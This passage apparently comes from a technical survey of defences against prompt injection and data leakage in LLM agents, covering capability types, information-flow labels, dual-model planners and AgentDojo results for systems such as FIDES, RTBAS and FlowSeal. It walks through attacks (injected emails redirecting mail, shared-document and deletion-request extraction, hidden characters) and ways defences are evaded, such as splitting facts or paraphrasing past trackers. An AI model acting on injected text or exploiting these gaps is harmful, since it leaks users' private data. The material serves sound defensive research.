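Zhang tested the runtime on 33 scripted tasks. It carried out 119 effects, none of them unauthorised, while 20 of the 29 effects carried out by a simple wrapper that passed tool calls straight through were unauthorised. The runtime also never refused a permitted action. When Zhang removed the rule that limits the rights of child agents, one unauthorised effect got through. In 12 further runs with a real model, the agent behaved safely and completed its task every time.

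The scripts followed fixed plans, so they show that the runtime enforces its rules, but not how a model responds to an injection. Zhang doesn't claim to stop untrusted text from changing an agent's plan.

### Capabilities in programming languages

A third group of designs is closest to Hardy's solution. The agent writes a short program instead of requesting tools one at a time, and a compiler rejects the program if it tries to use a right it doesn't hold. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this in Scala 3. Code can write to a file only if it holds that file's capability, and a function's type records which capabilities it may use. *LACUNA* (2026) uses the same Scala feature and compares such a type to a whitelist fixed before the program runs.

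A function whose type lists no capabilities can compute a result but can't save or send anything. Odersky and colleagues protect secrets by keeping them in a sealed container that only such functions can process. For example, the agent can have a trusted model summarise a secret document, but the summary stays sealed. If the agent's program tries to write the secret to an ordinary file from inside one of these functions, the compiler rejects the program before it runs.

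Odersky and colleagues assume that the agent's own model may be hostile. When the secrets were held in containers, none reached the agent's output in 131 trials with each of two models. Without the containers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%. MiniMax leaked them in 8 of the 11 trials in which the user asked for them directly or posed as someone entitled to them.

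These agents performed about as well writing programs as they did making ordinary tool calls. Three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher on simulated customer-service tasks when they wrote programs. On software repairs, MiniMax solved 41.7% of problems with programs and 43.3% with tool calls. Odersky and colleagues note that their system doesn't prevent an agent from producing wrong answers, revealing a little information through how long its program takes, or misusing an outside program it has permission to run.

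*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), which uses Haskell, gives an example of a file-reading function that accepts only an unforgeable token called a Path, not a file name written as text. An agent with a Path for a folder can make one for a file inside that folder, but not for anything outside it.

Other rules search the text of a command for forbidden patterns. In March 2026, a fault in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, let forbidden commands through when they followed another command on the same line, because the software compared only the first command with its list. Even without such faults, a rule that forbids a command from opening a certain file can miss a permitted command containing a small Python program that opens the same file.

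Zhou and colleagues also tested a defence without having to write a successful injection. Their undefended models had already resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack setting, so the usual test couldn't show whether the rules helped. They therefore simulated fully successful injections by replacing a subagent's instructions with the attacker's. The rules in this test reduced a subagent's rights according to the source of the data it had read. They raised the number of attacks resisted from 425–621 of 735, depending on the model, to all 735, but cut the number of tasks completed from 494–558 to 294–351.

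This kind of test avoids the problem of weak attacks because the injection always works. However, the simulated attackers pursued the benchmark's fixed goals and didn't look for harm that the rules allowed.

### Misusing legitimate rights

Suppose the Project X user wants a full, confidential summary sent to the manager and a short public update sent to a client. The agent needs a capability for each recipient. An attacker sends an email claiming that the client has signed a confidentiality agreement and should receive the full summary. If the agent acts on this email, it sends the full summary to the client. The user granted the capability to send to the client, so a rule that checks only the tool and the recipient would allow the call.

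Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop attacks that use only the permissions a task needs. They left out two AgentDojo injection tasks in which the attacker steers the agent from one legitimate hotel to another, arguing that an attacker who controls a listing could simply falsify it and fool a person too. That is a reasonable scope for Progent, but it leaves users unprotected against being steered to a hotel the attacker chose.

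Narrower rights help when software can detect the harmful choice from the call itself. A rule can cap a payment, restrict a hotel booking to one city or limit an agent to one email, but it can't check whether a paragraph in a summary is true.

Someone also has to write rules that are narrow enough to limit an attacker but broad enough for the agent to finish its work. Using a model to write them saves effort, but the quality of the rules then depends on the model. PACE avoids this by using ordinary software, which needs a description of every tool. Li and colleagues prepared policies for each benchmark before the final tests. Odersky and colleagues' system needs about 1,000 lines of shared code, plus a few hundred for each kind of work. This is probably more practical than writing rules for every task, because people can review the code once and reuse it.

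Asking the user to approve each risky action would avoid some of this work, but Odersky and colleagues warn that people tire of such requests and stop reading them. The client's email would be hard to judge anyway if the request showed only the recipient and the text, because the user would also need to know that the text came from confidential files and that a stranger's email had prompted the agent to send it. Progent's rules don't use this information either, because they check a call's arguments without tracking where those arguments came from.

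## Information-flow labels in the agent loop

Information-flow control supplies this missing history. Software gives each piece of data an integrity label, which records whether an untrusted party could have influenced it, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it. Anything made from that data inherits its labels, and researchers call the untrusted or secret status that spreads this way "taint". Before a tool call runs, ordinary code can check whether a stranger's text could have influenced it. The simplest version, however, stops an agent from doing much once it has read a stranger's email.

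### Labels and joins

Dorothy Denning set out the theory behind such labels in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). The model has a set of labels and an order between them, written ⊑, in which higher labels are more restrictive. If a ⊑ b, information labelled a may flow to a place labelled b. For example, public ⊑ secret, so a public fact may flow into a secret file, but not a secret fact into a public file.

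When a program combines data labeled a with data labeled b, the result needs a label at least as restrictive as both. The least restrictive such label is the join, written a ⊔ b. A lattice is an ordered set of labels in which every pair has a join and a greatest lower bound, though agents need only the join.

Kenneth Biba applied similar thinking to integrity in 1977. Earlier military models stopped secrets from flowing down to people without clearance, while Biba's model stopped unreliable data from flowing up into reliable data. In Denning's notation, trusted ⊑ untrusted, because trusted data may flow anywhere but untrusted data may not flow into places that require trust. One of Biba's rules, the low-water-mark policy, lets a program read anything but lowers the program's integrity to that of the least reliable data it has read.

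These are the joins for four common kinds of label:

| Kind of label | First item | Second item | Join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Public | Secret | Secret |
| Permitted readers | {A, B, C} | {B, C, D} | {B, C} |
| Integrity | Trusted | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Possible writers | {A, B, C} | {B, C, D} | {A, B, C, D} |

If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. Anyone who could have changed either document could have influenced the summary, so its set of possible writers includes those of both documents.

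A system can track integrity and confidentiality together by giving each item a pair of labels and joining each half separately. For two items labeled a and b, checking the joined label once against a policy's limit p is as strict as checking each item separately, because a ⊔ b ⊑ p exactly when a ⊑ p and b ⊑ p. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that remember earlier requests, relies on this property when it checks a tool's arguments.

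Some companies already have suitable labels. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of mail servers that mark external messages and the document classifications in Google Workspace and Microsoft SharePoint. Its method, like others in this field generally, assumes that the labels are correct. A wrong label, such as "trusted" on server logs that record outsiders' text, would undermine every later check.

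### The taint-tracking loop

FIDES, the system in Costa and colleagues' Microsoft paper, adds labels to the agent loop. Its basic version keeps one running label for the whole conversation, much like Biba's low-water mark:

1. The system message and the user's request start with the least restrictive label, trusted and public.
2. Whenever a message arrives, the program adds it to the conversation and joins its label to the running label.
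3. The program sends the conversation to the model. The model's response receives the running label, because the program can't tell which parts of the conversation the response depended on.
4. If the response requests a tool call, the choice of tool and every argument inherit the response's label.
5. The program checks the labelled call against the security policy. If the call fails, the program doesn't run it.
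6. If the call passes, the program runs the tool and labels the result. It then returns to step 2.
7. If the response is a final answer, the program gives it to the user with its label.

The label in step 6 is a join of several others. For a tool f, it is

ℓ(result) = ℓ(f) ⊔ ℓ(arguments) ⊔ ℓ(everything f may have read).

A tool that fetches email returns an untrusted result even if the request was trusted. A tool can label its whole result or label each field separately, such as an email's subject and body.

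The program also puts this label on anything the tool may have written. Otherwise an agent could remove a restriction by saving data and reading it back. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that sends its own user a private message and then calls a tool that returns sent messages as public data, which removes the secret's label even though the secret never left the system.

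Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies for step 5:

- **Integrity:** A consequential call needs a trusted context. The program joins the labels of the tool choice and all the arguments, and the result must be trusted.
- **Confidentiality:** Data may go only to permitted readers. If the data's label permits the readers in set S, and the call would send the data to the people in set R, everyone in R must also be in S.

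Both checks are ordinary code, so injected text can't override them. A reply to the user counts as inconsequential, so the agent can always answer. *SPA* is stricter about replies, checking each item before displaying it and redacting any that fail.

### Project X with labels

Suppose the mailbox contains a colleague's progress report and the attacker's email, with the report at the top. The company labels the text of every email as untrusted. Only the user, the manager and the colleague may read the report. The attacker's email came from outside, and anyone may read it.

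The user's request is trusted and public. The model asks to fetch the recent emails, and the call passes because reading mail isn't consequential. The two emails then enter the conversation, and the running label becomes untrusted, with the user, the manager and the colleague as permitted readers. Every call the model requests from now on carries that label. The program would check the two possible sending requests as follows:

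| Requested call | Integrity policy | Confidentiality policy |
|---|---|---|
| Send the top email to the attacker | Blocks | Blocks, because the attacker isn't a permitted reader |
| Send the summary to the manager | Blocks | Allows |

The integrity policy blocks the theft no matter how persuasive the attacker's email is. It also blocks the summary, because both requests come from a model that has read untrusted text. The summary would be blocked even without the attacker's email, because the colleague's report is also untrusted.

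The company could decide that mail to the user's own manager is not consequential. Only the confidentiality policy would then apply to that mail, and it would allow the summary but still block the theft. Costa and colleagues note that this policy doesn't prevent prompt injection but limits what an injection can achieve. Here, an attacker could still make the agent send the manager a false summary.

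A system can also enforce the integrity policy alone. Confidential data may then leave the company, but only if no untrusted text has reached the model. A user who tells the agent to send a confidential file to a client probably means it, and with no untrusted text in the conversation, the request can't have come from anyone else.

### What the labels guarantee

The classic standard for information flow is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One group of users doesn't interfere with another if the second would see the same things had the first done nothing.

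The definition also applies to data. We write d₁ =ₗ d₂ when two data stores, d₁ and d₂, contain the same public data but different secrets. A program P satisfies noninterference if P(d₁) =ₗ P(d₂) for every such pair. Someone who sees only the public results can then learn nothing about the secrets.

The integrity version replaces "secret" with "untrusted" and "public" with "trusted". Two runs that differ only in their untrusted data must produce the same trusted results. Content that meets this standard for an action is inert with respect to that action.

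Costa and colleagues prove a weaker property for FIDES, called explicit secrecy. It considers one path (the series of steps the agent took) at a time and requires that the steps themselves not copy a secret into a public place. Formally, if a function g describes what those steps do to the data store, then g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂) whenever d₁ =ₗ d₂.

Explicit secrecy doesn't cover what an observer could learn from which actions the agent takes. Suppose an agent reads a confidential memo and books a meeting with lawyers only if the memo approves a merger. The booking contains nothing from the memo, so it satisfies explicit secrecy. But anyone who sees the booking can infer that the memo approved the merger, which violates noninterference. Costa and colleagues also leave out clues such as timing and message size.

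They considered noninterference too restrictive for agents. To guarantee it, the program would essentially have to forbid any tool that might write public data once the agent had used any tool that might read secret data. An agent that had opened one confidential file couldn't update a public calendar, even if the update was unrelated to the file. They note that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on Android phones, make the same compromise.

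*SPA* partly restores the stronger property. Each step in a plan carries an additional label for the circumstances in which it runs. If secret or untrusted data determined whether a step ran, the step's result also inherits that data's taint.

The basic loop's integrity policy protects consequential calls against more than explicit copying of untrusted text. The model's response inherits the label of everything the model has read, whether or not the response copies any of it. If the labels are correct, a consequential call can run only when the model has read no untrusted text, so an injection cannot cause one.

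Under this strict rule, untrusted content can still stop consequential calls, though it can do nothing worse to them. If an attacker gets any text into the conversation, even a harmless sentence, the program blocks every later consequential call.

### One message taints everything after it

The policies block so much that the basic loop is hard to use. In AgentDojo's Slack setting, they cut the share of tasks the agent completed without an attack from 93.3% to 20.0%.

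Researchers call the underlying problem label creep. It is milder in conventional software, where each operation specifies its inputs. If a program computes c = a + b, then c needs only the labels of a and b. In a language model, every token in the conversation can influence every word the model produces, so the only label certain to be safe for the output is the join of the labels of all those tokens.

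The running label also never becomes less restrictive. If the agent opens 20 web pages and uses only one, the other 19 still affect the label. The restriction remains even if the user moves on to another subject.

One remedy is to ask the user to approve each blocked call, but people tire of such requests, and Zhong and colleagues warn that some may stop using the agent. The full version of FIDES instead hides untrusted results from the model that chooses the actions. Other researchers have tried to estimate which inputs influenced a response, so that the other inputs need not taint it.

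### Estimates that can't break the guarantee

Suppose an agent searches the web for the population of New York City. A trusted page gives 8.4 million, and an untrusted page gives about 8 million. The model answers 8.4 million. The basic loop labels this answer untrusted, although the trusted page alone would have been enough.

Siddiqui and colleagues designed a method for cases like this. With just two labels, trusted and untrusted, it works as follows:

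1. The model answers using all the documents.
2. The system tests how likely the model would have been to give the same answer using only the trusted documents.
3. If the answer remains about as likely, the system runs the model again with only the trusted documents.
4. It discards the original answer and returns the new one, with a trusted label.

Step 2 uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. If the model gives the words of an answer the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the perplexity is (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n), which is 1 when every word has probability 1. The answer passes if removing the untrusted documents raises its perplexity by no more than a chosen tolerance, which was 0.2 in the agent tests. An answer would then pass if its perplexity rose from 1.1 to 1.2, but not if it rose to 1.5.

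The estimate in step 2 can be wrong, and an attacker can try to manipulate it. The label is still safe, because the model wrote the returned answer without the untrusted documents in its context. A mistake produces a worse answer, perhaps one that lacks a fact found only in an untrusted document.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on two sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. In many cases, the correct answer really did need an untrusted document. In the others, the method replaced the untrusted label with a trusted one this often:

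| Test | Cases where a trusted label was possible | Smaller model (7B) | Larger model (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent conversations | 20 | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| Questions about news articles | 647 | 56.7% | 39.3% |

On the news articles, 23% of the smaller model's upgrades left out a document that the correct answer needed. Results were better in the agent test, but it was tiny. In a third test, each question came with 14 documents that all had different labels, giving about 16,000 possible combinations. The method found exactly the right combinations for 86% of questions. Asking the model which documents it had used worked for 2% of questions with the smaller model and 13% with the larger one.

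Richer sets of labels can require many more model calls, and in the worst case the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of documents. An attacker can also plant distracting text that changes the original answer, so that the trusted documents no longer support it and the system can't upgrade the label.

If it is known in advance that an application will need a trusted answer, the application can skip the estimate and retrieve only trusted documents. The method is most useful when nobody yet knows what the answer will be used for. It wouldn't help with the Project X summary, because the progress reports are untrusted and nothing else contains the same information.

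RTBAS makes its estimate before the model responds. A screener reads the conversation and marks the parts that matter for the next step. RTBAS joins the labels of those parts, hides anything with a more restrictive label, and then lets the model choose an action. If the action violates the policy, RTBAS asks the user whether to proceed.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a language model that judges which parts are relevant. The other measures how strongly a small open model attends to each part, and feeds those measurements to a classifier. The classifier was right 81% of the time on test data. Its errors don't let tainted data through under a cleaner label, because RTBAS hides whatever the chosen label doesn't cover. Instead, the user gets unnecessary requests for approval when the screener marks too much, and the model may lack information it needs when the screener marks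 too little.

On AgentDojo's 629 security cases, RTBAS prevented every attack that violated its policies, and the agent's task completion under attack fell by less than 2%. In a separate test of accidental leaks, the calls it ran without asking the user matched those of an ideal system in all but one task. When RTBAS does ask, the protection depends on the user's answer.

RTBAS can hide more when its labels are more detailed. In the Project X case, the screener should mark the colleague's report as relevant. If the only integrity labels are trusted and untrusted, the chosen label becomes untrusted, which also covers the attacker's email, so the model would see both. Zhong and colleagues mention that an integrity label could instead list the sources that influenced the data. The chosen label would then name only the colleague, and RTBAS would hide the attacker's email unless the screener had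 marked it too.

### Estimates that security depends on

An approach that takes less computation is to keep the model's original response and drop the labels of inputs that seem not to have influenced it. If that estimate of influence is wrong, tainted data can get a clean label. *Sightline* (2026), a paper on tracking data through programs that use language models, explains that merging all the labels never misses a flow of information, while any method that leaves some out may miss one. A program can rely on such a method only if it comes with a figure for how often it misses a flow.

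*GIF* (2026) replaces all-or-nothing taint with a measured amount of influence. It calculates how much information the model's output carries about small changes to the numerical representation of a passage. A passage has little influence by this measure if such changes barely affect the output. This could miss an injection that controls the agent so firmly that small changes make no difference. To show that a passage is inert, a measurement would have to cover every text an attacker might have put there, not just those close to the actual one.

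A system can also use an estimate to decide whether information is safe to release. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, studied agents that hold one person's private data while dealing with others who want it. The attackers used no prompt injection. In one attack, someone shares a document and asks the agent to fill in its own section, which calls for the private details. In another, the document mixes real and invented facts about a person, and the attacker asks the agent to delete the incorrect ones. The agent writes nothing private, but the attacker learns which facts are true from what it leaves in place.

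The shared-document attack extracted 52.2% of the sensitive items, and the deletion-request attack extracted 75.6%, from an agent whose prompt included consent checks. The agent started these checks when it noticed a request for information, but it took the attackers' requests for ordinary office work.

Shim and colleagues' system, FlowSeal, labels private records by owner. Ordinary code intercepts every tool call and tracks which records the agent has read. When the agent tries to send something to an unfamiliar recipient, a separate language model compares the message with the protected records and returns either SAFE or BLOCKED. FlowSeal cut leaks to 0.5% for the shared document and 2.3% for the deletion request. In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion request extracted 34.7% of items against an earlier defence and none against FlowSeal.

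Because code decides when to consult the checker, an attacker can't persuade the agent to skip it. But the checker's answer is still a judgement by a language model. Shim and colleagues prove that no protected information reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly answers SAFE, and that exception carries a great deal of weight. They measured this by replacing the checker with fixed answers:

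| Checker | Items leaked through the shared document | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always answers BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Always answers SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The difference between 0.5% and 1.3% comes from about three runs out of 315, so it may be chance. The other differences are too large to be chance. With labels but no estimate, the agent completed no tasks, partly because every recipient in the test was unfamiliar and the data's owner ignored requests for permission. The checker made the system usable, but security then depended on the checker's accuracy. An attacker could look for its errors, for instance by splitting a fact across several messages that each seem harmless. Shim and colleagues suggest this attack but did not test it.

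FlowSeal also withholds information that it should share. When the owner was willing to consent, it completed 32.7% of legitimate disclosures, compared with 61% to 86% for the prompt-based defences.

In the published FIDES loop, ordinary code makes the policy checks, not the language model as Shim and colleagues write. Leaving the checks to the model would expose FIDES to the same confusion.

An estimate does less harm when it only helps people investigate afterwards. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced NeuroTaint in April. The tool examines the log of a finished run and works out which untrusted source affected which consequential call. It doesn't block anything. In the Project X case, it could identify the email that made the agent write to the attacker.

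NeuroTaint looks for several kinds of evidence, starting with the cheapest:

1. It adds a unique string to each untrusted result and searches for that string in later calls.
2. It looks for wording that the source and the call share.
3. It compares their meanings, first using the whole source and then smaller pieces of it.
4. If it finds no match, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call had the source contained neutral text.

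NeuroTaint also saves labels with the agent's memory, so it can connect two sessions if the agent stores a confidential forecast on Monday and puts it in a report on Thursday.

Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios, 200 of which had untrusted content affecting a sensitive call. NeuroTaint found 187 of those 200 and raised 16 false alarms, while their version of FIDES found 108 and raised 106.

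The comparison is weaker evidence against FIDES than it appears. The benchmark counts a false alarm whenever untrusted text could have affected a call but didn't, and FIDES blocks such calls by design. The version they tested also raised no alerts in four of the benchmark's 20 agent frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and may reflect how they set it up. One attack they say FIDES misses is a poisoned search result that changes which tool the agent calls. In the loop that Costa and colleagues published, that call would be labeled untrusted because the model had read the search result.

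Thirteen misses in 200 is probably acceptable for an investigator, who has other evidence to go on. The same miss rate would be more dangerous in a system that used the estimates to decide which calls to allow. Ten of the 13 misses involved content whose meaning had faded through repeated paraphrasing or a delay in the agent's memory, and an attacker can write an injection that tells the agent to paraphrase.

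## Separating the planning model from the reading model

In the basic labelled loop, the model that chooses the agent's actions also reads the emails. If a second model reads them instead, the first can stay untainted. An agent built this way can finish many ordinary tasks without untrusted text determining which tools it calls, although the text can still corrupt the values passed to those tools.

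### Willison's two models

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed an agent with three parts:

- The planner, which Willison calls the privileged model, receives the user's request and can call tools. It never reads untrusted content.
- The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. Willison assumes that an attacker could take control of it at any moment.
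- The controller is ordinary software. It runs the tools and stores their results as variables, which the planner can name but not read.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email:

1. The controller passes the request to the planner.
2. The planner asks for the latest email and names the variable that should hold it, `$VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name.
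4. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise `$VAR1`.
5. The controller replaces the name with the email's text and sends the prompt to the quarantined model.
6. The quarantined model writes a summary. The controller stores it as `$VAR2` and tells the planner only that the summary is ready.
7. The planner writes a reply to the user that contains the name `$VAR2`.
8. The controller puts the summary in place of the name and displays the reply.

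If the email contains an instruction to delete all the user's mail, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model has no tool for deleting anything. It might copy the instruction into the summary, but the summary never reaches the planner. Willison stresses that the planner must never see anything the quarantined model writes, because the output could repeat an injection. The only exception is an answer that software can check, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

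Willison called the design "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and worse to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner would undo the protection. The user also reads the quarantined model's output, so an injected email could make that model encode the user's private text and ask the user to paste the code into a website to see a funny picture of a monkey. Even if the controller refuses to display links, the user can still copy and paste the text.

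### An address the planner cannot see

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes a planner that has the quarantined model extract an email address from untrusted text. The controller stores the address in a variable, and the planner calls the sending tool with that variable as the recipient. An attacker who wrote part of the text can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The planner still makes only the calls it planned, but one of them sends the user's message to the attacker. The planner can't detect the change because it never receives the address itself.

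The Project X request is safer because the user has already said to send the summary to the manager. If the manager's address comes from a trusted source, the attacker's email can't redirect the message. But the quarantined model reads that email before it writes the summary, so the summary may still be false.

Beurer-Kellner et al. note that when an agent drafts a reply, the quarantined model could do subtler harm by hiding private data in the draft with invisible characters or adding a new injection aimed at the user's colleagues. In a blog post on the paper, also titled *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) recommends assuming that anyone who gets text into a model controls everything it then produces.

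Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, uses machine-checked proofs to examine what the split prevents. The method compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that the reference agent would not also reveal. Three small agents show where the dual design holds and where it fails:

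- **No labels.** The plan gives the quarantined model the user's private notes and a stranger's email, asks for a reply and sends it to the stranger. An injection can make the model quote the notes.
- **Labels on data.** The reply inherits the notes' private label, so the software refuses to send it and the notes stay secret. It also refuses an honest reply that reveals nothing, because that reply has the same label.
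- **Labels and a branch.** The plan sends the stranger 1 or 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public, so the label check passes. An injection can make the answer depend on the notes and so reveal a fact about them.

Explicit secrecy doesn't cover the last case either, because the secret affects which message the agent sends without appearing in it. The first case suggests giving the quarantined model only the text it needs for each question, so that when it reads the stranger's email it has no private notes to quote.

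### Hiding only what would taint the context

A planner that can't read any tool results is at a disadvantage even when the results are trustworthy. FIDES, the system from Costa and colleagues, uses labels to decide what to hide:

1. A tool returns a result with labels on its fields.
2. The program compares each label with the running label of the conversation.
3. If adding a field would make the running label more restrictive, the program stores the field in a new variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
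4. Otherwise, it adds the field to the conversation.
5. When the planner uses a variable in a tool call, the program substitutes the stored content, which keeps its own label.

The planner might see who sent an email, if the mail server has authenticated the sender, but not the email's text. The conversation and the planner's next choice of tool therefore stay trusted.

Separate labels also allow more precise policies. The program can require a trusted recipient and a trusted decision to send, yet accept an untrusted message body. The basic loop can't make this distinction, because it gives every argument the same label.

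The planner can read a variable's hidden text with a tool called `inspect`, but that text then taints the conversation, as in the basic loop. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with CaMeL, a related system whose plans can't depend on what its tools return.

A planner can still act on facts about text it can't read. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to add a coworker to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. The program hid the channel names and the messages, but the planner could still count the messages and pick the empty channel. Anyone who can post in those channels could change the counts, and so change which channel the agent picks, without writing an injection.

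### Forwarding and summarising three emails

Costa and colleagues compare planners on two tasks. The first is to send someone the top three emails in the user's mailbox as a Slack message, and the second is to send a summary of those emails the same way. The security rule requires the planner to generate each tool call from trusted inputs.

| Planner | Forward three emails | Summarise three emails |
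|---|---|---|
| Basic | `read_emails(3)`, then `send_message(user, text)`. Breaks the rule. | `read_emails(3)`, then `send_message(user, summary)`. Breaks the rule. |
| With variables | `read_emails(3)`, then `send_message(user, #read_emails_0)`. Follows the rule. | `read_emails(3)`, `inspect(#read_emails_0)`, then `send_message(user, summary)`. Breaks the rule. |
| With variables and a quarantined model | The same two calls as with variables alone. | `read_emails(3)`, `query_llm("Summarize...", #read_emails_0)`, then `send_message(user, #query_llm_0)`. Follows the rule. |

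The basic planner breaks the rule because it has already read the emails when it requests the message. A planner that uses variables can forward the emails without reading them. It would have to read them to write a summary, so it gives that job to the quarantined model and sends on the result without reading it.

The rule protects the decision to send the message and the choice of recipient, but not the summary. Costa and colleagues note that one of the emails could contain an instruction for the quarantined model to leave the summary empty. A stricter rule could also require the message body to be trusted, but it would block even accurate summaries of untrusted emails.

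### Tasks that a blind planner can complete

Both examples are data-independent tasks, meaning that one fixed sequence of tool calls solves them whatever the data says. Let D be the set of all data the agent might find, and let S(d) be the set of action sequences that solve the task when the data is d. Each sequence consists of tool calls and a final reply. The task is data-independent if

⋂_{d ∈ D} S(d) ≠ ∅,

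which means that at least one sequence belongs to every S(d). For the summary task, such a sequence exists if we compare calls as the planner writes them, with variable names in place of the emails' text. The planner then makes the same three calls for every mailbox, even though the text that the program substitutes is different each time.

A planner that receives only the user's request and the names of variables gets the same input whatever the emails contain, so it makes the same calls. The text of the emails therefore cannot affect its choice of tools or recipient. Such a planner can solve a task for all possible data only if some fixed sequence of calls does. If that sequence exists, a capable enough planner can work it out from the request alone.

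All other tasks are data-dependent. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to add the meeting to the calendar. No fixed sequence of actions works both with and without a request, so the planner has to learn from the emails whether there is one.

Costa and colleagues classify 26 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks as solvable by a planner with variables alone. Another 51 also need a quarantined model, and the remaining 20 are data-dependent. Data-dependent tasks make up over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks but only 5% of the office workspace tasks. A user who asks the agent to read a bill and pay it relies on the bill for the amount and the recipient.

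### Attacks and completed tasks on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1. They used GPT-4o for the attacks, and the attacker knew which tools the agent had. With the policies off, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. No attacks succeeded against either when the policies were on.

With its policies off, FIDES let 21 attacks through because its planner could open variables and act on what it read. A planner that used variables but couldn't open them resisted every attack, even without the policies. A much simpler defence, which prompts the model to discard unneeded tools before it starts, let 20 attacks through, so FIDES did better only with its policies on.

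FIDES's result of zero successful attacks depends on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo's scoring program recorded three successes against FIDES with the policies on, but Costa and colleagues discounted them after checking each one by hand. Some were tool calls that the policy had blocked, and others were actions that it allowed. Costa and colleagues also excluded attacks that only changed the agent's words, which FIDES doesn't try to prevent, such as making the agent praise a place the attacker chose.

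The labels were also unusually favourable. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels were certain to cover every attack in the test. A company has to label its data without knowing where attackers will put their text.

In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the account password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner, which could see the amounts and dates but not the descriptions, judged a large transaction suspicious and changed the password. The policy allowed this because it treated the amounts as trusted, even though an outsider who sends the user money chooses the amount.

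These are the shares of user tasks that each planner completed with the policies on and no attack:

| Setting | Basic, GPT-4o | FIDES, GPT-4o | Basic, o1 | FIDES, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 37.0% | 59.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Slack | 20.0% | 47.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |
| Travel | 73.0% | 41.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 37.5% | 52.5% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Average of settings | 41.9% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 60.8% |

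Hiding restored some of the usefulness that the policies had removed, and the better reasoning model restored more. Secure operation still scored 34 percentage points lower with GPT-4o and 23 points lower with o1 than the basic planner with the policies off, which averaged about 84% with either model.

Travel was the exception, because the policies allow many travel tools to run after the planner has read untrusted text, as long as no confidential data leaks. The basic planner could use these tools freely, while FIDES also required GPT-4o to handle variables correctly, which it often failed to do.

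Some of FIDES's other failures were by design. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies exist to prevent. Others were mistakes by GPT-4o, which mixed up variable names or unnecessarily tainted the conversation. Lucky guesses also raised the scores. A planner that couldn't read hotel reviews sometimes guessed the best-rated hotel, and AgentDojo counted the task as complete.

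### Newer models and a released version

Kolluri and colleagues later ran FIDES on three OpenAI models from 2025. They also tested PRUDENTIA, a version whose planner can see the labels and policies and has to explain why it wants to open a variable before doing so. These are the shares of AgentDojo tasks completed without any human approval:

| Model | Basic planner with policies | FIDES | PRUDENTIA |
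|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 35.5% | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 42.5% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 43.4% | 57.1% | 72.7% |

With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA completed about as many tasks as the unrestricted basic planner (72.3%). The planners in the earlier tests therefore lost some of their usefulness because they didn't know the rules and opened variables they could have left closed. Knowing the rules helps only if the model can plan around them, and GPT-4o did worse with PRUDENTIA than with FIDES.

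A planner that doesn't read untrusted content can be more reliable than one that reads everything. Kolluri and colleagues also used WASP, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated GitLab and Reddit websites. All its user tasks are data-independent, such as posting a comment. Injections diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site, but never diverted PRUDENTIA. PRUDENTIA also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent in every comparison. Kolluri and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary agent being confused by instructions that PRUDENTIA's planner never saw.

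*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives an idea of how much FIDES's policy reduces task completion without FIDES's planner. It applied the policy to AgentDojo's own GPT-4o agent, together with one of the benchmark's built-in defences. Attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time, but the agent completed only 33.2% of tasks when nobody was attacking. Under a policy with separate rules for individual actions and arguments, it completed 62.5%, and attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time.

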